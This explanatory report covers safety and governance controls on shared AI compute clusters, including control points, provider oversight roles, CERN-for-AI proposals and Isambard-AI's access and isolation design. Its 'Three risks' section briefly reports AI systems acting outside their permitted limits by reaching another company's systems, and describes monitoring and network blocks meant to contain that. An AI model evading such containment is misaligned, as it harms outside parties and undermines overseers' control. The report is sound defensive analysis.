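# Building safety testing and governance into shared AI training and computing infrastructure

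## What a shared AI cluster is and where controls can be placed

A shared AI cluster is a large group of connected AI chips that several people, teams or organisations use under one operator. The operator, which may be a university, a cloud company or the infrastructure team of an AI company, runs the cluster and sets its rules. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, called the model's weights, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Hardware on that scale costs so much up front that many developers rent it or apply for time on it. They then train their models on machines that someone else administers and that other users share.

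The operator can therefore see some of the work and can stop it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers of computing power can act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of rules for AI. How far an operator can do so depends on where in the system it places its checks and whether the platform applies them to every job or leaves them to each project.

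### Three kinds of shared cluster

Scientists receive allocations of computing time on public research computers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of a British national resource for AI research, has 5,448 GPUs, the usual AI chips. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has 10,752 GPUs of the same family and also runs climate models and other simulations. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model Apertus was trained on this shared machine. Its largest version took about three months and over six million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one GPU working for an hour). According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the successor project reserved about 150 nodes, later growing to 600 (a node is one computer in the cluster), and for a time it trained at night and on weekends because unrelated projects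 needed the machine.

Commercial clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, rent computing to customers. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) compares them with public supercomputers. A supercomputer typically gives its users direct access to the hardware. A cloud puts a layer of software between customer and machine, which separates tenants (users, projects or customers with their own walled-off work) but somewhat reduces speed. The paper's criticism that supercomputers lack separation between tenants is too sweeping for the newest machines. CSCS runs several logically isolated platforms on Alps at once, and Isambard's engineers, who could not readily adopt the cloud's methods without losing speed, were still building their own form of separation in 2024.

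Some cloud companies also offer a managed training service, on which customers train or adapt a model through an interface without controlling the machines. An operator can check much more on such a service than when it rents out bare machines. A company that rents out bare machines knows the customer's bills and some basic technical data about hardware use. Heim and colleagues point out that it cannot confirm what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. On a managed service, the customer gives the data to the operator's own training software, so the operator's systems already hold much of what a check would need.

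The tenants of an AI company's internal research cluster are the company's own research teams. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) briefly describes one such cluster, which OpenAI built on Microsoft's Azure. An internal cluster can therefore itself be a tenant on a commercial cloud. It then has two operators, the AI company and the cloud provider, who can see different things. Heim and colleagues still count a company that supplies computing to its own teams as a provider. Otherwise, it could escape rules on computing providers by declaring that it had no customers.

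### The parts of a cluster

The American standards institute NIST published a reference layout for research computers in *High-Performance Computing Security: Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). The layout divides a cluster into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. AWS has shown customers how to set up the same four zones on its cloud.

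The access zone connects the cluster to the outside world. It contains the identity system, which establishes who a person is and what they may use, and the login nodes, the shared machines on which users prepare their work. The management zone holds the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run, when, and on which chips. A job is one piece of work, such as a training run or an evaluation. Research computers mostly use a scheduler called Slurm, while clouds and AI companies favour Kubernetes, which also manages long-running services. Other software in the management zone configures every machine and regularly checks whether it still matches that configuration.

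The computing zone contains the compute nodes, each with four GPUs on Isambard-AI, and the fast network that lets thousands of them work together. The storage zone holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The management zone collects logs from all four zones. The scheduler's own log is limited but useful. On Isambard, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, lets users look up past jobs, the resources each one used, and the code that shows how it ended.

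Ordinary users never need to enter the management zone. Tenants cannot control a check that runs there, but they can edit or leave out one that runs inside their own software. On Alps, many checks would fall inside tenants' software, because CSCS lets researchers bring their whole software stack. Concentrating power in the management zone also creates a risk. Guo and colleagues warn that the scheduler acts with high privileges on behalf of every user, so a breach there can spread widely.

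### One training job and its five control points

Suppose a university team wants to train a language model on Isambard-AI. The operator can check or stop the work at five points: when it admits the user, when the user submits the job, while the job runs, when the job saves a checkpoint, and when the model leaves the cluster or the job connects to anything outside it.

Admission begins with an application for computing time. If it succeeds, an official called the allocator creates a project with a fixed budget and end date and invites the project leader, who logs in with a university account and accepts the terms of use. The leader then invites the rest of the team. According to workshop slides from the British research programme ExCALIBUR (2024), the leader is legally responsible for the project. BriCS lets leaders invite anyone within the limits of their responsibilities, and it has no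 control over a project's hours or length. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the identity system used for admission. The system registers only people whom a project has authorised, issues login certificates that soon expire, and blocks researchers who have left the university that vouched for them. The allocator therefore judges the project, the leader chooses the people, and the operator's system verifies their identities. A commercial cloud has no allocator, and its nearest equivalent is a know-your-customer check, which verifies a customer's identity before granting access to large amounts of computing power.

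The team next writes a script that specifies what to run, on how many chips and for how long, and submits it to Slurm. According to BriCS's *Job scheduling*, the larger second phase of Isambard-AI immediately rejects a job that exceeds the user's limits. A job within those limits starts only if the project has enough hours left for the full time requested. These checks cover only the amount of computing requested, so a dangerous job of modest size would pass them. At the same stage, OpenAI uses Kubernetes policies to restrict a job's privileges and network access. In both cases, the platform can automatically refuse a job before it runs, and an operator could add a safety condition to the same mechanism.

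Once the job is running, the operator can cancel it or watch its telemetry, meaning measurements such as power draw, chip use and network traffic that do not require reading the user's code or data. Isambard's identity system also has a "kill switch" that people outside the Isambard team can operate. It cuts off one user or, in an extreme case, everybody. But BriCS's *How Isambard works* says that users need not stay logged in while an ordinary job runs, so cutting a connection does not by itself end the job; somebody must also tell the scheduler to cancel it. BriCS does not stop running jobs when a project's budget runs out; only new jobs have to wait.

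A long training run usually consists of several jobs. The Apertus team, whose runs used up to 4,096 GPUs according to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), trained in a series of time slots. At the end of each slot, the job saved a checkpoint, and the next job resumed from it. Each job is submitted separately, so the operator has repeated chances to ask for something before training continues.

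The fourth control point is the checkpoint. On Isambard, it goes into working storage, where each user gets five tebibytes. The team saves it to recover from a crash, but it is also a complete model that someone can copy, or test while training is paused. That makes it a natural place for an evaluation gate, where work cannot continue until specified safety tests have produced results and someone has judged them. Apertus used its checkpoints to resume training, and a gate would make permission to resume depend on the tests.

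Practice differs most between the kinds of cluster at the last point, where models and data leave. The Apertus team intended to release its model and did so in September 2025, together with the training code and an account of the data. Isambard makes no backups, so its users have to copy their results elsewhere before a project ends. Guo and colleagues note that research centres also tend to keep ordinary firewalls off the machines that transfer data, because firewalls slow the traffic. By contrast, OpenAI's research cluster blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, and access to stored weights needs the approval of several people and expires after a set period.

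Outside connections can cause problems well before a model is released. During the Apertus project, someone used CSCS machines to fetch web pages on a large scale, for instance to check whether site owners had opted out of text collection. Internet providers took the traffic for a possible attack. Coles and colleagues report that if the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every other project on Alps could have lost access to outside services. CSCS later changed its procedures and monitoring.

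### Built-in and added controls

A built-in control is a check or limit that the platform applies to every job, whatever the project chooses. An added control is one that the operator leaves to each project or installs after the platform is in use.

Time limits show the difference between built-in and added controls at the third control point, the running job. *Timeouts and possible causes*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explains that users state how long a job will take and the scheduler kills it when that time has passed. This stop is built-in because users cannot opt out. Bar-Ilan University's system suspends a job at the limit and puts it back in the queue, but the university tells users to write their own code to save progress. The Apertus team added such a control on Alps, using scripts that tracked the time and saved a last checkpoint shortly before the slot ended.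 If a script had failed, the time limit would still have stopped the job, but some training would have been lost. Without a platform limit, a job with no such script would have kept running.

These time limits exist to share a machine fairly and are no evidence that a safety stop works, but they do show where an added control is weak. If a failed safety test were the trigger instead of elapsed time, a stop command in each project's script would protect only against projects that had included it and written it correctly, while a command in the scheduler would cover all of them. However, a built-in stop needs a condition that the platform can read. The platform can easily read elapsed time from outside a job, but it usually can't read the result of a safety test unless it runs the test itself or the project reports the result honestly.

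An "added" control may be one that came late or one that teams can decline, and a late control can still be compulsory. OpenAI once focused its monitoring of model behaviour on the runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a stated level of capability. The final step still depends on staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

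### Three risks

Controls on a shared cluster address three dangers. The first is misuse by a user, who may train a harmful model or run work unrelated to the purpose of the allocation. The second is theft of a model, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues address in a report on securing weights for the research organisation RAND. The third is an AI system acting outside its permitted limits during training or testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they reached another company's systems.

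| Control point | Misuse by a user | Theft of a model | AI system outside its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of the user | Checks on identity and purpose | Secure login, few accounts | Little effect |
| Submission of the job | Limits on size and type of work | Separation from other tenants | Limits on tools and network access |
| Running job | Telemetry, power to cancel | Alerts on unusual access to files | Monitoring of the system's actions, power to cancel |
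| Saved checkpoint | Tests for dangerous abilities | Several approvals to read the weights | Tests of behaviour before training resumes |
| Export or outside connection | Review before release | Block on unlisted destinations | Block on unlisted destinations |

Admission does little about the third risk because the researcher who started the job was authorised to use the cluster. It is also weak against theft by an insider, who can log in with valid credentials. For both risks, the operator has to rely on controls that apply after login.

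The block on outgoing traffic helps protect against two of the risks, but they place different demands on it. In 2024, OpenAI presented its list of permitted destinations mainly as a way to protect its model weights from theft. An AI system that can write and run code also tests the block from inside the cluster, possibly for as long as the job runs. After the July incident, OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to open a route to the internet.

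## Arguments for and against giving the operator safety duties

Governments already make some private companies check on their customers. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks must keep records and act against money laundering. Heim and colleagues propose treating companies that supply computing power to AI developers similarly. AI regulators often rely on what developers report about themselves. A computing provider could give them a second source of information and a way to stop work that breaks the rules. The proposal is about very large training runs and deployments, mostly on commercial infrastructure, so not all of it applies to a university machine or a company's internal cluster.

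### The operator's four roles

As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and sabotage. That takes guarded buildings, up-to-date firmware, firewalls and separation between tenants. A provider that keeps intruders out of its storage protects every developer who rents from it, and can spread the cost among them. The customer still has to look after its own accounts and staff. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

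A record keeper stores information about who used which machines, when and how much, without analysing it. Providers already collect most of this for billing and maintenance, so the role would mainly require a rule on what they must keep and who may see it. If an AI system caused financial loss or injury, investigators could use the records to trace who had developed it. Governments could also use anonymous totals to see which parts of the economy get computing power.

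A verifier checks whether a customer's claims are true. Suppose developers have to notify the government before training a model above a certain size, and one of them claims to be training several small models instead. The provider can compare that claim with the developer's use of the machines and ask for an explanation if they do not match. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably confirm a large customer's identity, recognise large-scale training, and estimate how much computing it used. Providers could not check safety tests on rented machines in the same way.

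An enforcer restricts or withdraws access. Providers are technically able to do this because they control the machines and accounts, but they need rules on when to do it. For example, a rule could require the provider to refuse a very large allocation until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Milder steps include slowing a job down or reducing the number of chips it uses. Closing an account is routine, but acting against a particular model is much harder because the provider would have to know which model the customer is running.

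Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. A provider might have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks could never have produced, and a violation it does detect may warrant a milder response.

### Why large-scale computing is a workable point of oversight

Because chips are physical objects, they are easier to govern than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy, often without leaving a trace. Heim and colleagues give three reasons: outsiders can detect chips, an operator can exclude people from using them, and both can count them. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and a few run the data centres that hold them. Large training runs also needed chips in the same place, at least with the technology of 2024. A regulator that works through providers therefore deals with few organisations, each of which serves several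 AI developers. A provider can also adjust access from day to day, whereas a government that restricts chip exports has little control over a chip once it has left the country.

A provider can also use the amount of computing a customer rents to decide whom to check. It can estimate a customer's maximum by multiplying the number of chips rented, the peak speed of each chip, the rental time, and the share of peak speed that real work achieves. The 2023 American executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days to reach that threshold, at 34 per cent of peak speed. Very few customers rent that much, and a provider could ignore those who rent less.

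The same filter lets public research computers through. Isambard-AI's GPUs are of the same generation as the H100, but it has less than a tenth of those 60,000 chips. A single project would need the whole machine for more than two and a half years to reach the threshold. Any safety duties for its operator would therefore have to be based on something other than scale, such as the conditions attached to public money, the subject of the project, or tests of the model itself.

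### The argument for building controls in early

Who should hold these duties is one question, and when to build the controls is another. The case for building them before tenants arrive can run as follows:

1. Jobs come to depend on the network paths, permissions and shared services that exist when their authors write them.
2. Changing these things later interrupts work, and the interruption grows with the number of jobs that depend on them.
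3. Projects left to themselves apply uneven safety checks.
4. Sooner or later, the operator will need some checks that cover every job.

If all four hold, the operator should build the checks into the platform before it opens.

The first three premises are empirical. An operator could test the first by closing one outgoing network route on a small part of the cluster and counting the jobs that fail. The Apertus project on Alps, for example, relied on the centre's connection to fetch web pages for part of its data work.

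To test the second premise, researchers would need to compare clusters that made a change before opening with clusters that made the same change afterward, and count the computing time and staff hours each lost. They would have to separate planned maintenance from emergency repairs, because a change made during a scheduled shutdown may take very little of either. OpenAI's pauses in training while it tightened its controls in 2026 are one example of a disruptive late change, but there is no cluster built with those controls from the start to compare it with.

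Testing the third premise would require an audit of the projects on a single cluster, recording which tests each one ran, on which checkpoints, and what result counted as a pass. The audit would support the premise only if projects with similar risks had very different checks, since projects as different as a climate model and a chatbot should not face the same tests.

The fourth premise is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Somebody who thinks nearly all jobs on a university cluster are harmless could accept the other three premises and still see no reason to act.

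*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, comes closest to a published version of this argument. It proposes that countries and companies pool their AI development, first designing secure chips and data centres, then working out how to make advanced AI safe, and only then building the most capable systems. Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably take any advances that the partners pooled before securing them. He adds that the best-protected part of existing AI chips was too small to hold a full-sized model, and that no single company could press NVIDIA to change this while demand for chips was so high. An operator that buys chips without such a feature cannot add it later with a software update. Brundage argues from these points without measuring the drawbacks of delay, and he expects the stages to overlap in practice.

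Controls built early can also turn out to be wrong. Heim and colleagues expect the patterns providers use to recognise training runs to shift as algorithms and hardware change, and they want governments to keep revising any compute threshold. An operator that never updated its original rules could end up blocking harmless work and missing dangerous work.

That is a good reason to keep the rules adjustable, but not to delay building the mechanism. An operator could send all outgoing traffic through one controlled route, build the scheduler so that it can require approval, make it possible to hold a job at a checkpoint, and set the tests and pass marks later. The four premises support this modest version better than they support a complete set of safety rules from the first day.

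### Objections and replies

**The operator sees too little.** Telemetry does not show what a model is learning. Heim and colleagues reply that even knowing the kind and amount of work is useful to a regulator, and researchers have had some success inferring both under test conditions. For more detail, Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip runs the customer's code and produces a signed statement about it. The customer could then prove which evaluation it ran and what result it got without showing the provider its model.

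Nobody had fully validated these methods in production when the paper was written. The objection therefore holds for safety tests on bare rented machines, the checks that matter most for an evaluation gate. It is weaker for managed training services and internal clusters, where the operator can see more.

**Oversight threatens privacy.** Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that data protection law, such as the European Union's GDPR, mainly protects individuals. A provider could keep its records private and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But they concede that detailed measurements from inside a machine might reveal something about a customer's data. Governments can also demand data that providers hold. In 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access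 to at least 42,000 accounts.

Confidential computing would reduce the information that a provider can see and hand over, so oversight would depend more on the proofs that customers supply. The users of a public research machine are individual scientists and students, so an operator that logs their work cannot defend the practice by saying that it affects only companies.

**Customers will move to laxer operators.** Developers use data centres over the internet, so they can switch to one in another country fairly easily. Heim and colleagues therefore call international coordination essential. They suggest a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, and discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. Restricting sales would work only while the countries imposing the limits keep their lead in chips, and it could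 damage their own chip industry. Customers may also try to hide or divide their work, so Heim and colleagues want providers to share information, with privacy protections, to help detect this.

The objection that users could move to another operator is strongest for commercial clouds, which compete for the same customers. A university group with a free allocation on a national machine would have to apply to another public centre or find money to go elsewhere. A research team inside an AI company cannot take its work to another operator.

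**Dangerous models will need less computing.** If developers learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips, a threshold that catches the riskiest runs today will miss them later. Prices give a rough idea of how fast efficiency can improve. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report on a proposed European AI laboratory, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost 100 to 200 times less to use than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and seemed to perform about as well. However, the price of using a model gives little direct evidence of what it cost to train. The report adds that OpenAI had to build larger systems before it could make the cheap one.

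Heim and colleagues give a reply close to that last point. They argue that new abilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that use a great deal of computing, so watching the largest runs gives governments some warning. They would also look for other signs of risk, such as training on biological sequence data, and they accept that oversight through computing may become less useful with time. The objection is much weaker against tests at a checkpoint, because an operator that tests what a saved model can do learns about a dangerous ability however few chips the project used.

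**Operators will gain too much power.** A few companies already dominate cloud computing, and new duties could make it harder for small rivals to enter the market. A customer wrongly cut off in the middle of a long training run could lose a great deal. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the rules would cover so few customers. They also propose openly available tools for smaller providers, formal rules on who may use large-scale computing, and an appeal process. Users of public clusters need a way to appeal too, since a researcher who loses an allocation may have no other machine of the right size. Operators would keep their power under these measures, but they would have to follow rules that others can check.

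**The hardest case is when the operator is also the developer or has close ties to it.** Google trains its models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties with the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues say that providers and developers this closely linked have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower protection, inspections by the regulator, licences for large providers, and rules that keep provider and customer independent of each other.

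All of these bring in somebody from outside, which implies that an operator cannot be an independent check on its own company. An infrastructure team is still useful because it can apply the same network rules and monitoring to every research group, and it may notice a fault that the group itself has missed. But it answers to the same executives as the researchers, and those executives decide whether a safety concern is worth a delay.

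### The "CERN for AI" proposals

Some reformers would change who owns the cluster. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets its member states share machines that none of them could afford alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" apply this idea to computing power, but they describe different institutions. Some advocates want a laboratory that studies safety and builds no leading models of its own. Others want Europe to have its own source of advanced AI. Brundage wants companies and countries to merge their efforts into one civilian project that would eventually overtake all others, so that it could slow down for safety without falling behind.

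Juijn and colleagues drew up one of the more detailed designs for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, and their own breakdown comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| About 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
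| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| About 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations, including governance | €1 billion |

The laboratory's core mission would be to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy, meaning safe and reliable. It would run three to ten research programmes in parallel on approaches that companies neglect, and its leaders would divide the computing power among the programmes. The chips would be on no more than five campuses, because training slows when chips are far apart.

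Juijn and colleagues propose two security tiers, based on a RAND scale that runs from level 1 to level 5. The lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, would cover open research. Models that exceeded internally set risk thresholds would move to the higher tier, at levels 3 and 4. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. A unit inside the higher tier would assess risks from the laboratory's own models and from outside, and report its findings to national authorities. Juijn and colleagues want this unit to be independent of regulators so that companies would be less afraid to report incidents to it.

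CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up published in early 2025, is mainly about oversight. A board of member-state representatives would have the final say on strategy, while the laboratory's leaders would run it day to day. Two independent expert boards would advise the member states, one monitoring whether the work stayed true to the mission and the other dealing with scaling and deployment. The laboratory would commit at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending to foundational research, including the study of what happens inside AI models.

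Two documents would set the rules. A Safety and Security Framework would state which protections apply once a model passes a given level of ability. If a model became capable enough in synthetic biology, for instance, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and guard it better against theft. The deployment board and the director of security would make sure staff followed the framework. A Responsible Governance Plan would list in advance the events that trigger tighter oversight of the laboratory itself and the measures that follow. CFG proposes the plan because the laboratory would otherwise have to redesign its governance under great pressure.

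This resembles the modest version of the argument for early design, because it settles the procedure at the start and adds heavier measures only when they become necessary. The hard part is choosing measurable triggers. CFG would start from the safety frameworks that AI companies had already written, which it described as the most advanced available.

Controls would also apply before a programme starts and when its models are released. A new programme director would spend three months refining and defending a plan before starting, and the leadership would then assign the programme to a security tier. The laboratory would publish most models openly and license riskier ones to qualified companies. It would keep the most dangerous on its own machines and let customers use them only as a service.

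Public ownership would weaken the profit motive, but the same laboratory would still run the cluster and build models on it. CFG wants the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the first day, so the governments on the board would have their own reasons to want quick results. The expert boards would help only if the member states listened to them. Governance and data centre maintenance share a €1 billion budget line, about 3 per cent of the total, although the staff and computing budgets would cover some of the safety work.

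Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London, suggests that a facility devoted to safety research might persuade companies to give outside researchers access to their models, and could produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to pay for. But the institute also expects serious difficulties. Big scientific projects tend to run late and over budget, although an operator can add AI chips in stages more easily than physicists can extend a particle accelerator. A facility without the most capable models would depend on companies for information about theirs. Its researchers might lose touch with the places where risks first appear, and some risks become visible only after people use a system. Large technology companies could also dominate the facility.

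Some advocates of an international treaty go further and regard the whole idea as a distraction. They think AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research would not supply either. In their view, a new European laboratory would probably start well behind the leading companies and would give them no reason to behave differently. A merger of those companies, combined with a pause, might make the world safer, but these advocates do not expect rivals to agree to it. They would rather have governments agree now on limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

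Heim and colleagues' findings on American law partly support this reply. In 2024 providers could already cut off any customer, but no American law explicitly required them to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used for harm. More research would not have filled that gap. Chatham House also warns that technical work could draw attention away from regulation.

The critics' position is weaker where enforcement depends on unsolved technical problems. An inspector must establish what a developer trained and whether the model passed its tests, and cloud providers could not yet confirm such details in 2024. A treaty that limited dangerous abilities would also need reliable tests for them. Research on these problems would help an inspection body do its job, but it could be funded without a €30 billion laboratory. The critics' doubts are harder to answer for the full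 CFG design, because most of its budget would pay for chips and buildings, and the companies whose systems cause the most concern would remain outside it.

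## Engineering designs for access control and isolation

An operator can carry out the duties proposed for it only if it knows who is using the cluster and can keep each tenant's work separate. Isambard-AI is a good example of how engineers do this, because its builders published their design and had no older system to work around. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, the project began in late 2023 without a data centre or an operations team. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, called for a single security architecture, built from the ground up to resist sponsored hackers and corporate spies. Alam and colleagues finished the access system in under six months, and thought it a great advantage that their small team had few older services to run.

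Isambard's design follows zero trust. Supercomputers have usually checked users at the edge of the network and trusted everything inside it, to avoid slowing traffic between machines. Under zero trust, each service checks the user again and grants access for one session at a time. Isambard's engineers applied this to logins and administration. As of 2024, they had not yet extended encryption to the fast network that connects the chips, partly because of concerns about speed.

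### From invitation to running job

Suppose a project leader invites a doctoral student to work on Isambard-AI. She first has to prove who she is, so she chooses MyAccessID, a service of the European research network association GÉANT. It sends her to her university's login page, and the university confirms her identity. Employees of companies and government bodies, including the British AI Safety Institute, cannot use this route, so they log in through an "identity provider of last resort" that the Isambard team manages.

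She also needs the project leader's invitation. BriCS ties each invitation to one email address, so a friend could not use hers if she forwarded it. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides on Isambard's security, describes one central register of users, projects and roles, which the other services use.

A newer system, AIRRPortal, is the entry point to several national machines. Once a project receives its award, AIRRPortal automatically creates the accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, so any human judgement about the project's purpose has to happen before then.

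To log in from her laptop, the student uses SSH, a standard encrypted way of giving commands to a distant computer. SSH relies on a pair of keys: a private one that stays on the laptop and a public one that the other machine can check. On many systems a key works until somebody removes it. On Isambard it works only with a certificate, which she obtains in four steps:

1. A program called Clifton takes her public key and opens a login page.
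2. She logs in through her university, and Isambard's identity service confirms the result.
3. The portal supplies a list of her active projects and her account name on each.
4. A certificate service signs her key together with this list and returns the certificate.

BriCS makes the certificate valid for 12 hours, so a thief who copied it along with a user's private key could use them only until it expired. An attacker who controlled the user's laptop while she was working could still act in her name.

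Her connection passes through a bastion, a minimal computer that only relays SSH traffic. The firewall between the site and the public internet has no other opening. If she uses a web browser instead, the data centre opens an outgoing tunnel to a public cloud, and her traffic comes back through it after another identity check. The identity service also runs on that cloud, so an intruder who broke into it would not be directly inside the data centre.

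A user connects to a login node with a Linux account that exists only for one project. If she joins a second project, she gets a second account, and a program she runs for one project does not automatically have her permissions in the other. She reaches the compute nodes through the scheduler and has no route to the management zone. BriCS closes her command session if she types nothing for 24 hours.

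Administrators face stricter checks. Alam and colleagues planned for about 20 administrators, each with a physical security key. At least one other person confirms a new administrator's identity. Administrators reach the management machines through a separate private network, and no single account can control every service.

People outside the group also monitor it. The university's central IT department runs the programs that forward logs from the bastions and login nodes, and the security company NCC Group monitors those logs day and night. Outsiders also hold two kill switches, one for users and one for the administrators' network. This makes it hard for a single administrator to silence every alarm, which partly addresses the concern that operators will gain too much power.

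Alam and colleagues warn that the many separate zones can confuse people and will be harder to manage as the number of services and users grows. They also note that the login federation covers a limited set of research institutions and that the fallback for everyone else is not federated, so no outside employer's system authenticates those users each time they log in.

### The threats in each zone

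The Isambard team based its layout on the zones in NIST's reference design and added a separate zone for security monitoring. Guo and colleagues analysed the threats to each of NIST's four zones. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a later draft, set out who should be able to enter each zone.

| Zone | Who may enter | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
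| Access | All authorised users and administrators | Guessed passwords, hijacked sessions, floods of traffic, harmful downloads |
| Management | Administrators | Takeover of software that acts with high privileges |
| Computing | Administrators, and users on the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | Data left behind by an earlier job, leaks between tenants, faulty or abusive programs |
| Storage | Administrators; users reach their files from other zones | Deleted or falsified data, mishandled sensitive files, disk failure without a backup |

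These boundaries limit the damage from a break-in only if privileges in one zone do not carry over to another. Guo and colleagues warn that in some cluster configurations, full control of one compute node amounts to full control of them all.

NIST has a general catalogue of security controls for government computers. Its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), published in May, adapts 60 controls to supercomputers. The draft version also adapted 60, out of the 287 controls that NIST recommends for moderate-risk systems and one that the draft added.

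Many of the draft's changes loosen rules that would otherwise interrupt research. Users need a second proof of identity to enter the cluster, but not to move between its machines under the same identity. Operators often let sessions continue without a new login because a forced logout could leave a long job hanging. A list of approved programs may be impractical where researchers write their own software.

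The draft also recommends that operators log the management zone in the most detail, followed by the access, storage and computing zones. This order suits the search for intruders, who can do the most harm by taking over the management software. It suits AI oversight less well, because training takes place in the computing zone. An operator that wants to reconstruct what an AI system did on a compute node would have to log more detail there than this ranking calls for. Detailed logging is difficult in that zone because thousands of nodes may record the same event, and nodes without disks have nowhere to keep their records if the central logging service fails.

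In the draft, Guo and colleagues add that a cluster with several tenants may need its own overlay. Isambard-AI and commercial AI clouds both serve several tenants.

### Separating one tenant from another

The cheapest way to separate tenants is to give each user an account and let the operating system enforce file permissions. Guo and colleagues note in their 2024 guidance that this is often the only barrier between users, so a serious flaw in the operating system can remove it. Even with separate accounts, users on a shared login node may be able to see which commands others have run and which jobs they have submitted.

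Network rules stop one tenant's programs from contacting another's. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European research platform that restricts traffic between users' programs by default. The programs can communicate only through addresses that their owners have opened, and each address requires an access token. The platform also gives research groups and institutions their own partitions, with separate resources and settings.

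A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. The operator can limit which files, network connections and operating-system functions the program may use. However, containers on the same node share its operating system. They can also bring in insecure software that some auditing tools cannot detect.

A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a tenant who takes control of it still faces another barrier. Commercial clouds usually work this way, with the loss of speed that Garcia Lopez and colleagues note. IBM reported in 2023 that it had cut the loss to less than 5 per cent on Vela, its own AI cluster, though this is one company's figure for one design. On a training run of six million GPU hours, about the size of the largest Apertus run, a 5 per cent loss would amount to 300,000 GPU hours.

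An operator can also reserve whole nodes for one tenant. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a platform that universities and companies would share, gives sensitive projects their own hardened nodes and checks everything before it leaves them. Under the plan, nobody could both request and approve a new dataset or a larger quota. Reserved nodes avoid most leaks through shared chips, but they sit idle when their tenant has no work.

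The fast network makes all of this harder. During a large training run, GPUs on different nodes constantly exchange results, and the network lets one node read or write another's memory directly. This saves time by bypassing the operating system, but it also bypasses the operating system's protections. Encryption would restore some protection. In the draft overlay, however, Guo and colleagues say that encrypting internal traffic may be impractical for now and suggest private networks with no route to the outside instead.

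The shared file system has a similar weakness, because each node's operating system usually decides who may open which file. The operator therefore has to keep any machine it does not control from connecting to the storage. Encrypting the whole file system protects it against outsiders but does not isolate users from one another. Giving each user or group a separate key would isolate them and stop even administrators from reading the files, but the operator could then test a saved checkpoint only if the tenant cooperated.

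Data can also stay in a GPU's memory after a job ends. Guo and colleagues recommend clearing the GPUs between users, and possibly restarting the node. This delays short jobs proportionally more than long ones. If clearing a node took five minutes, it would add about a third of 1 per cent to the length of a 24-hour job, but 50 per cent to a ten-minute job. Guo and colleagues advise operators to measure how much each security tool slows the machine, but they publish no measurements.

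*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes a stricter form of separation that the Alan Turing Institute and three universities designed for research on sensitive data, on machines including Isambard-AI. The tenant gets a secure area on the supercomputer that is hidden from the host system and other tenants. The area has two sub-networks, and the isolated cluster inside it has no direct public connection. A separate trusted environment sends jobs in and collects the results.

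This arrangement protects the data by preventing the operator from seeing inside, so strong isolation can work against oversight. The operator could still control who submits jobs and what comes out. To learn what ran inside, it would have to rely on the tenant's word or on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software running on it.

### What to decide before building

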